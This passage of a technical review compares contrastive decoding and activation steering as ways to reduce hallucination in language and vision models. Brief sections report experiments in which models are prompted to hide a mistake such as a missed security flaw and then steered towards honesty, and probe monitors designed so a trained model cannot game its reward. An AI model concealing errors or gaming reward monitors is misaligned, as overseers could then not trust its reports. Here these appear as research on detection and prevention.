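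They also applied VCD and SID under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. VCD lowered LLaVA's score on MME's perception questions from 1,475 to 1,390 and raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 21.6% to 25.4%. SID did almost as badly, with 1,396 and 24.9%.

### Does the correction depend on whether the answer is wrong?

Bendre and colleagues (July 2026) looked for a signal that accuracy scores could miss. If a contrast suppresses hallucinations, it should push a hallucinated "yes" towards "no" more strongly than a correct "yes". They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B 9,000 POPE questions and took the roughly 3,700 that it answered with "yes", of which about 260 were hallucinations. For each one, they measured how far the contrast moved the logit of "yes" relative to that of "no". The AUROC shows how well the push towards "no" separates hallucinations from correct answers:

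| | AUROC | Average push towards "yes", hallucinations | Average push towards "yes", correct answers | Hallucinations pushed towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's result was no better than guessing, and it made nearly every hallucinated "yes" more certain. ICD shifted answers in the right direction, but too weakly to matter, since the median answer was 3.16 away from the boundary between "yes" and "no". This is probably because the weakened runs still contain much of the information about whether the object is present. A probe recovered this information from their activations with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.94, so much of it cancels in the subtraction.

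An AUROC near 0.5 could also mean that the test is too crude to find a real effect. To check this, they built an artificial correction from a probe that predicts whether the object is in the image, and this correction reached an AUROC of 0.89. They then added weaker and weaker selective signals to each method's own pushes. The test still detected signals 9 to 24 times smaller than the average push.

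Another control replaces the contrast with a single constant, added to the logit of "yes" on all 9,000 questions. The best constant was about 0.84, equivalent to answering "yes" whenever its probability is above 30%. It gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for VCD and ICD, and 85.89% for SID. The 86.86% is slightly optimistic because the constant was chosen on the same questions. Replacing each method's pushes with their average needs no such tuning, and it raised VCD's accuracy to 86.48% and SID's to 86.43%, while lowering ICD's by only 0.11 points. VCD would therefore be more accurate if it applied the same push to every question, even though the method is supposed to work by varying the push.

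The case against SID is weaker. Bendre and colleagues dismiss its AUROC of 0.691 because hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in SID's pushes. That share is low partly because only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinations. SID pushed correct answers towards "yes" by 1.5 more than hallucinated ones, which is useful information with an unhelpful constant on top. They tuned the threshold for ordinary decoding but not for SID, and SID with its own best threshold might have beaten 86.9%.

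### The same controls on captions

Captions have no "yes" bias, so here the main suspect is the constraint. Bendre and colleagues measured the share of 500 captions with a hallucinated object, using $\beta = 0.1$ throughout:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
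| Greedy, no contrast | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding was best on every model. VCD and SID include the constraint, but on the two newer models they were 3.5 to 6.1 points worse than the constraint alone, so the contrast must have undone much of the constraint's benefit. SID beat the constraint on LLaVA, but by only eight captions.

The constraint may help more by removing very unlikely words than by making sampling resemble greedy decoding. On 60 open-ended questions, LLaVA's answers shared 34% of their distinct tokens with greedy answers and 28% with freely sampled ones without the constraint, and 41% and 31% with it. Bendre and colleagues take the constrained figures as a sign that the constraint moves sampling towards greedy decoding, but the shift at this setting is small.

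They then kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random numbers that had the same average and spread and contained no information about the image. With noise matched to VCD, 51.4% of LLaVA's captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. With noise matched to SID, the share was 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID. They drew new noise at each step. If all tokens shared the same draw, the noise would not have changed their probabilities, and this control would be just another run of the constraint alone.

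Their last measurement is harder to interpret. Among the object words in the captions, all three methods raised the logits of hallucinated objects more often than they lowered them, on all three models. But a higher logit makes a word more likely only if the logits of competing words rise by less. Among the top ten candidates at each step, SID's average adjustment was higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones on LLaVA (+0.51 versus −0.19), Qwen2.5-VL (+0.57 versus +0.23) and InternVL3 (+1.08 versus +0.43). VCD and ICD showed almost no difference. These averages combine words from different steps, so they do not show that SID raises the logit of a real object relative to that of a hallucinated one when both are candidates at the same step.

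Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that their yes/no analysis covers one model and one benchmark, and that CHAIR recognises only 80 types of object.

### Real and absent objects in direct competition

In *CONCOR* (November 2026), Chen and colleagues set up this competition by asking the model which one of five objects was visible in each of 2,000 MSCOCO photographs. The four absent objects were one that often appears alongside something in the photograph, one that fits the scene, one that doesn't fit it, and one chosen at random. For a photograph with a backpack, these were a person, a dining table, a zebra and a sink. They asked each question five times with the options in different positions, and the model had to get at least three right.

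The researchers read the logits at the answer position before any constraint applied. With $\Delta_i = z_i - z_i'$ for the amount an option loses in the weakened run, their contrastive grounding margin is

$$\mathrm{CGM} = \Delta_{\text{true}} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\text{absent}} \Delta_i$$

A positive margin means that the contrast favours the true object over the average absent one. A push shared by all five options cancels, so nothing like the "yes" bias can affect the margin. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are:

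| | Average margin | Margin positive | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy, $\alpha = 1$ | Accuracy, $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | | | | | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

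VCD again fails to improve accuracy, while the other three methods improve it by 6 to 12 points. Tripling $\alpha$ helped ICD and AvisC, whose contrast nearly always favours the true object, but hurt VCD and SID, whose contrast often favours an absent one. SID corrected the most errors, but it also made large mistakes, and a higher $\alpha$ magnifies those too.

The order of the average margins stayed the same when the researchers used photographs from two other datasets, Open Images and Objects365, and when they deleted 10% or 20% of the object labels to imitate incomplete annotations.

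ICD's success did not extend to InstructBLIP, where accuracy fell from 47.2% to 41.7% on the 7B model and from 21.8% to 12.8% on the 13B model. On the 13B model, the contrast favoured the true object on only 5.6% of questions. In both models, the misleading instruction went only to the module that connects image and text, which may explain part of the difference. Results also varied with question format. On the same 13B model, ICD's margin was positive on 86% of 200 questions with several correct options, and accuracy rose slightly. A contrast that works on one model or format therefore may not work on another.

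The accuracy gains in *CONCOR* are hard to interpret because the models sampled at a temperature of 1 and the paper includes no greedy baseline. If a weakened run gave all five options the same score, subtracting it would multiply the differences between the normal logits by $1 + \alpha$, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.25 for $\alpha = 3$. Greedy decoding would give the same answers as before, but the margin would be positive whenever the model already preferred the true object to the average absent one, and sampled accuracy would tend to rise with $\alpha$. AvisC and ICD show this pattern, so part of their gain may come from less random sampling. A greedy run would show how much.

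The best result on POPE, from AvisC, may not come from the contrast either. AvisC recognised more present objects (76.0%, up from 74.4%) and affirmed fewer absent ones (7.0%, down from 8.1%), so it did not simply say "yes" more often. But less random sampling also reduces both kinds of error.

A good margin did not guarantee good captions either. On AMBER, 48.0% of AvisC's captions contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4% without a contrast, 40.2% for ICD and 39.0% for SID. The researchers suspect that AvisC changes the earlier text in ways that make later errors more likely. When ordinary decoding continued captions begun by AvisC, the hallucination rate was 23.3%, compared with 21.3% when it continued its own. In another experiment, inserting a sentence full of colours and adjectives but no objects raised the share of continuations with a hallucinated object from 20.0% to 31.7%, mostly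 because the model then mentioned more objects.

### Why SID passes one test and fails another

The studies disagree about SID mostly because they measured different things. In the yes/no test, SID pushed the answer towards "yes" by 1.61 when the object was absent and by 3.11 when it was present, so it makes a false "yes" more likely when a user asks about a fork that isn't there. If the same pushes applied to a choice between that fork and a real napkin, SID would shift the choice towards the napkin by 1.5. *CONCOR* measures only this difference, while POPE also counts the push that both objects share.

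ICD's difference in the yes/no test was only 0.11, and in *CONCOR* its margin was small but usually positive. A small shift can change which of five close options is chosen, yet leave a confident "yes" unchanged.

Captions should resemble *CONCOR* more than POPE, because the model chooses between words. Yet none of the three studies shows a contrastive method beating greedy decoding on captions, and SID did worse than greedy decoding in both studies that compared them. Subtracting SID's contrast at every word seems to do more harm than good, even if the contrast contains some useful signal.

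### Mixture of Decoding remains untested

None of the three studies tested MoD, DeGF, Octopus or DeCo, so their results don't show that adaptive rules fail. *CONCOR* comes closest because it includes FuzzyCD, which adjusts the logits according to the model's confidence, but it uses FuzzyCD only in a count of descriptive words. MoD does not always subtract, and it reduced wrong "yes" answers on POPE's adversarial split, so the "yes" bias doesn't explain its gains there well.

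Less random sampling is a better one, since both MoD's strict constraint and its adding rule favour the most probable answer. Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *CONCOR*) did not compare MoD with greedy decoding. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* reports both sampling and greedy decoding for two of the same models, which allows a rough estimate of what greedy decoding would have gained on POPE's MSCOCO splits:

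| Gain over sampling (points of accuracy) | MoD | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, popular | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-VL, random | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-VL, popular | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-VL, adversarial | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Switching to greedy decoding could account for 65% to 92% of MoD's gain. The two papers used different set-ups, and their sampling baselines for LLaVA on the adversarial split differ by more than four points, so only a direct comparison can confirm this. DeGF and DeCo have results under greedy decoding, which makes their gains more credible.

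### Controls for a new decoding method

Each of these controls would expose a gain that some study has already found without a useful contrast:

- Run the method under greedy decoding and compare it with plain greedy decoding. If the method needs sampling, compare it with sampling under the same constraint, and also at a lower temperature.
- Report errors on present and absent objects separately, and include a dataset on which the model already says "yes" too often.
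- Replace the correction with one constant for all questions, chosen on separate data. To be fair to the method, tune its own threshold on the same data.
- Replace the second run's contribution with noise of the same average and spread, drawn separately for each token.
- For an adaptive rule such as MoD, compare it with always adding, always subtracting, and choosing between them at random in the same proportions.
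- Count how many wrong answers the method corrects and how many right answers it spoils, as Yin, Si and Wang recommend.
- For captions, report the length and the share of real objects mentioned alongside the hallucination rate.

Researchers also need to check how their code reads the answers. Jayakumar and Thilak found that published baselines for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial split range from 73.5 to 82.1 in F1, a wider spread than most of the gains in question. When they applied LLaVA's vocabulary entries for "yes" and "no" to Qwen2-VL, F1 fell to zero. Searching the generated text for "yes" or "no" can also fail, as it gave InstructBLIP the score of a model that always answers "yes". Jayakumar and Thilak recommend finding the right entries with each model's own tokenizer, recording the token the model produces and publishing the answer to every question. They took these precautions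 and used greedy decoding to test nine corrections of their own on LLaVA-1.5-7B, three of them contrastive, and none beat the uncorrected model.

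## Side effects, cost and comparison with prompting and training

A correction can pass all these controls and still be a worse choice than rewriting the prompt or training the model further. In tests on general concepts, no activation-steering method has both achieved its intended effect better than a well-written prompt and had fewer side effects. Few studies compare steering with prompting for hallucination, but in those studies the two perform more similarly.

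### Steering against a written instruction

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make Gemma 2 models bring each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance and fluency, and the harmonic mean of the three ratings was the overall score. Prompting averaged 0.894, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices, averaged 0.615. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, which learns its vector by gradient descent, averaged 0.543, while steering with the difference of means averaged 0.239.

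Linear probes detected the concepts with an AUROC of 0.940, but steering along the probes' weights scored only 0.098. This raises doubts about ACT and FASB, which normally steer along probe weights, although their probes use the activations of single attention heads and Wu and colleagues steered the residual stream. Steering with sparse autoencoder features also scored low, at 0.165. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later brought such features close to LoRA's score by using labelled data to choose them, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting.

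SteerScope, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), measures many more side effects. It tests 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Of its 15 metrics, one measures how clearly the concept appears in an answer, 11 measure side effects such as lost fluency, lost mathematical ability, bias and needless refusals, and three cover new languages and dependence on training data.

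On the 9B model, the steering method A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2, while the eleven other metrics worsened by an average of 12% of their range. Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but always with greater side effects. Weighting the side effects differently hardly changed this result. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When a few metrics carried most of the weight, this still held for 89% of the sets on the small model and 92% on the large one.

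Prompts have side effects too. On English prompts, an instruction to include the concept even where it makes no sense raised the 9B model's concept score by 1.45 but lowered relevance by 0.51 points. A prompt tailored to the concept raised the concept score by less, 1.08, but lowered relevance by only 0.04 points.

SteerScope's targets are all general concepts, and it uses TruthfulQA only to measure side effects, so its results may not carry over to hallucination. A model can easily follow an instruction to mention a bridge, but an instruction to be accurate doesn't identify which of its answers would be false. In the *HACK* experiments, asking Llama to be truthful even led to errors on facts it had learned. On TruthfulQA, examples in the prompt did at least as well as Inference-Time Intervention or ACT, and combining those examples with steering did best.

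### Do adaptive methods have fewer side effects?

Four of the steering methods in SteerScope adapt to the input. PSR learns a direction and a gate that sets the steering strength for each token. It has a version for all layers (A-PSR) and one for a single layer (S-PSR). AUSteer, the method from *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, also adapts its strength. HyperSteer has a network that generates a steering vector from a concept description and the current activations, and FLAS moves the activations in several steps through a learned flow. Yang and colleagues list only PSR and AUSteer as adapting their strength, but in HyperSteer and FLAS the steering direction can vary with the activations.

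The table shows changes in scores out of 2 on English prompts, with each method at its best overall strength:

| | Concept gained, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Concept gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR (adaptive) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| S-PSR (adaptive) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.33 |
| HyperSteer (adaptive) | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
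| FLAS (adaptive) | 1.06 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| AUSteer (adaptive) | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| RePS (static) | 0.92 | 0.48 | 1.39 | 0.66 |
| ReFT-r1 (static) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.24 | 0.91 |
| Difference of means (static) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

On the 9B model, S-PSR and HyperSteer produced the concept about as strongly as ReFT-r1, with at most half the loss of relevance. On the 2B model, the static method RePS beat S-PSR on both measures. AUSteer had no useful effect on either model. A-PSR has the best results among the steering methods, but it acts at every layer, which may matter more than its gate. The methods also learn their directions differently. Running PSR with the same direction at a fixed strength would show what the gate contributes.

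HyperSteer and FLAS also performed poorly on unfamiliar prompts. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the 9B model kept 76% of its overall gain with HyperSteer and 70% with FLAS, compared with 95% with the tailored prompt, 96% with A-PSR and 88% with the difference of means.

### Hallucination as a target and as a side effect

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods of steering against hallucination on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It measured each gain as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 60% to 80% correct counts as 50%.

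The results depended heavily on the model. On factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, two methods improved Llama's accuracy by about half, while steering had almost no effect on Gemma or Qwen. Another test measured whether models stay faithful to a supplied text. Four of the five methods made Gemma worse on average across both kinds of hallucination.

Reducing one kind of hallucination can increase another. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against factual errors, a vector from principal component analysis also made the model more faithful to supplied texts, but Contrastive Activation Addition made it less faithful.

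Steering against social bias changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma toward agreeing with left-leaning political statements and Llama toward agreeing with right-leaning ones. Steering can also weaken a model's other safeguards.

Siu and colleagues also tried a gate that steers only when the prompt's activations resemble a stored pattern. This was usually their most effective setting against hallucination, and it had fewer side effects than steering every prompt at unrestricted strength. In the bias tests, the gate triggered steering too often because the test prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it. The gate may therefore respond to types of prompt rather than likely errors, a limit it would share with FineSteer's gate.

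### When the labelled direction may not be the cause

A vector labelled "truthful" could reduce hallucination by changing something other than truthfulness. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score 67 behaviours. On average, steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or terser. A vector could therefore reduce false claims just by shortening answers, as VTI did with captions.

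Developers sometimes compare two vectors' directions to predict whether steering with one will affect the behaviour the other targets. Cosine similarity and its variants explained at most 23% of the side effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

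Ong and colleagues predict side effects from text that the model writes without steering. They learn a matrix $W$ that estimates how a change at the steered layer will look several layers later, and a probe $r_j$ that detects behaviour $j$ there. The predicted effect of steering vector $v_i$ on that behaviour is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

Suppose $v_i$ is (1, 0) and $r_j$ is (0, 1). The two are at right angles, so comparing them directly predicts no side effect. If the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.8), the method forecasts a side effect of 0.8. For the largest predicted effects, the method correctly forecast whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted the size of the effect less accurately.

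The SteerCheck experiments give another reason to be cautious about labelling a vector by the behaviour it produces, because quite different vectors can produce much of the same behaviour. On Qwen3-14B, with side effects held equal as before, Luo and colleagues found that random directions, nearly perpendicular to the anti-sycophancy vector, produced 26.5% of its effect on average. Other directions, more than 70 degrees away from it, produced 73%.

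Luo and colleagues also tested whether the vector made models correct false claims or just disagree with the user. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations, steering made the correct answer more likely when the user was wrong, but in three of them it made the correct answer less likely when the user was right. All four would count as successes on a benchmark that includes only mistaken users.

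The results differed in free text, where human raters found that steering helped DeepSeek-V2-Lite state 11 more of the 64 facts correctly when the user was wrong, without making it less accurate when the user was right. Qwen3-14B stated only one more correctly, although it was the only model to pass either of the earlier tests.

### Honesty without incoherence

The best evidence that adaptive steering can avoid side effects comes from experiments on honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to tell Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B to hide a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. They then steered the models towards honesty with one static and two adaptive methods, all using the same direction.

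Let $\rho$ be an activation's position along the honesty direction $\hat v$, and $m$ the boundary between honest and dishonest activations. One adaptive method, StMP, reflects dishonest activations across the boundary:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v & \text{if } \rho < m\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $m = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, an activation at −1 moves to 1, one at −3 moves to 3, and one at 0.5 does not move. The other method, StTP, moves all activations below the boundary to the same target.

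On Llama, all three methods raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 89. Coherence was similar partly because Herbster and colleagues looked for settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered model with an honest prompt. The tests of capability and repetition are therefore more informative. Static steering lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks and caused the most repetition over several turns. StMP preserved capability best and caused about as little repetition as the honest prompt alone. StTP reduced capability on Llama because it also steered many ordinary texts, which fell near or below the honesty boundary.

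The vector also worked outside its training scenarios. On MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with StTP and to 75.5% with StMP.

But a model can be honest and still be wrong, because honesty only requires it to say what it believes. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is honest when it says so. In Herbster and colleagues' scenarios, the system prompt states the truth and the model only has to reveal it. So their results, though encouraging about side effects, don't show that StMP would correct a mistaken belief.

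### Using internal signals during training

Steering can also be applied during training. In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built vectors for hallucination, sycophancy and evil, then fine-tuned models on data that encouraged these traits and compared two remedies. Subtracting the vector at inference reduced the trait but could also lower the model's general ability. Adding the vector during fine-tuning limited the trait and preserved more of this ability.

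Steering a model towards hallucination during training can stop the training from making hallucination worse. If the training data push the model towards invention and the steering vector already supplies that push, training changes the weights less in that direction. Developers then remove the vector before anyone uses the model. Preventing this increase in hallucination is different from correcting errors the model already makes.

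Probes can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that score well. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way to train Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds factual claims in the model's text, and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim is probably false, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it, and further probes score any retraction or correction. During training, these scoring probes read the original model's activations, so the model being trained can raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

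The trained model hallucinated 58% less when the monitoring probes kept running and it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model hallucinating less on its own. The corrections contributed 13 points, and leaving them in the text, where they influenced what the model wrote next, contributed 35. Without corrections in the text, the reduction was 31%, about the same as for the untrained model with monitoring and corrections in its text. Most of the benefit therefore depends on developers running the monitor alongside the model.

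Prasad and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label the probes' training data. Once trained, the probes cost about 90 times less per reward than Gemini. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to systems in which several agents look up documents before answering. It computes the reward from the size of the attention heads' outputs, using a component that stays frozen during training.

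### Data, access and computing time

The approaches need different things from a developer:

| | Labelled data | Access | Extra work per answer | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None, or a few examples | Text only | Longer prompt | Wording |
| Static steering | From one image (OSGA) to 5,918 texts (Inference-Time Intervention) | Activations | Almost none | Layer or heads, strength |
| Adaptive steering | Similar, often also used to train a probe or router | Activations | Usually little, but a second run for TLVS | As above, plus thresholds or network training |
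| Static contrastive decoding | Usually none | Logits, sometimes internals | Usually a second run | Contrast strength, plausibility constraint |
| Adaptive decoding | None for MoD, 10,000 preferences for Octopus | Logits, often internals | Usually a second run, but not for DeCo | As above, plus a threshold or selector |
| Fine-tuning | 72 examples per concept for LoRA in SteerScope | Weights | None | Learning rate, length of training |
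| Training with probe rewards | About 20,000 questions, with answers graded by another model | Weights | None for the model alone, up to 32 attempts per correction with monitoring | Probes, reward and training settings |

A company that can reach a model only through a hosted service can usually change only the prompt. For companies that have the weights, static steering is among the options that need the least computation to run, while MoD nearly doubles generation time. Steering is also easier to adjust than fine-tuning, because a developer can change its strength or turn it off without retraining.

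The methods that worked best in SteerScope often needed the most data. With only a few examples, HyperSteer and the difference of means kept a relatively large share of their effect with all 144 examples per concept, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more examples.

### The age of the tested models

Most of the hallucination studies use models that are now two to four years old. LLaMA-7B, LLaMA 2 and LLaVA-1.5 date from 2023, and Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. Some later experiments use 2025 models such as Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. The honesty experiments include models as recent as Qwen3.6 but don't measure factual accuracy. None of these studies steers a model from the same generation as Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra, whose developers control access to the activations.

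Using older models also makes it easier to compare methods. Wu and colleagues chose Gemma 2 because researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders for it. SteerScope still used it in October 2026, more than two years after its release.

Prompting may improve faster than steering as models get better at following instructions. In *AxBench*, the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 on Gemma 2 2B to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the score for the steering method ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52. But in SteerScope, the newer steering method A-PSR also improved on the larger model, so the drop may reflect a weakness of ReFT-r1.
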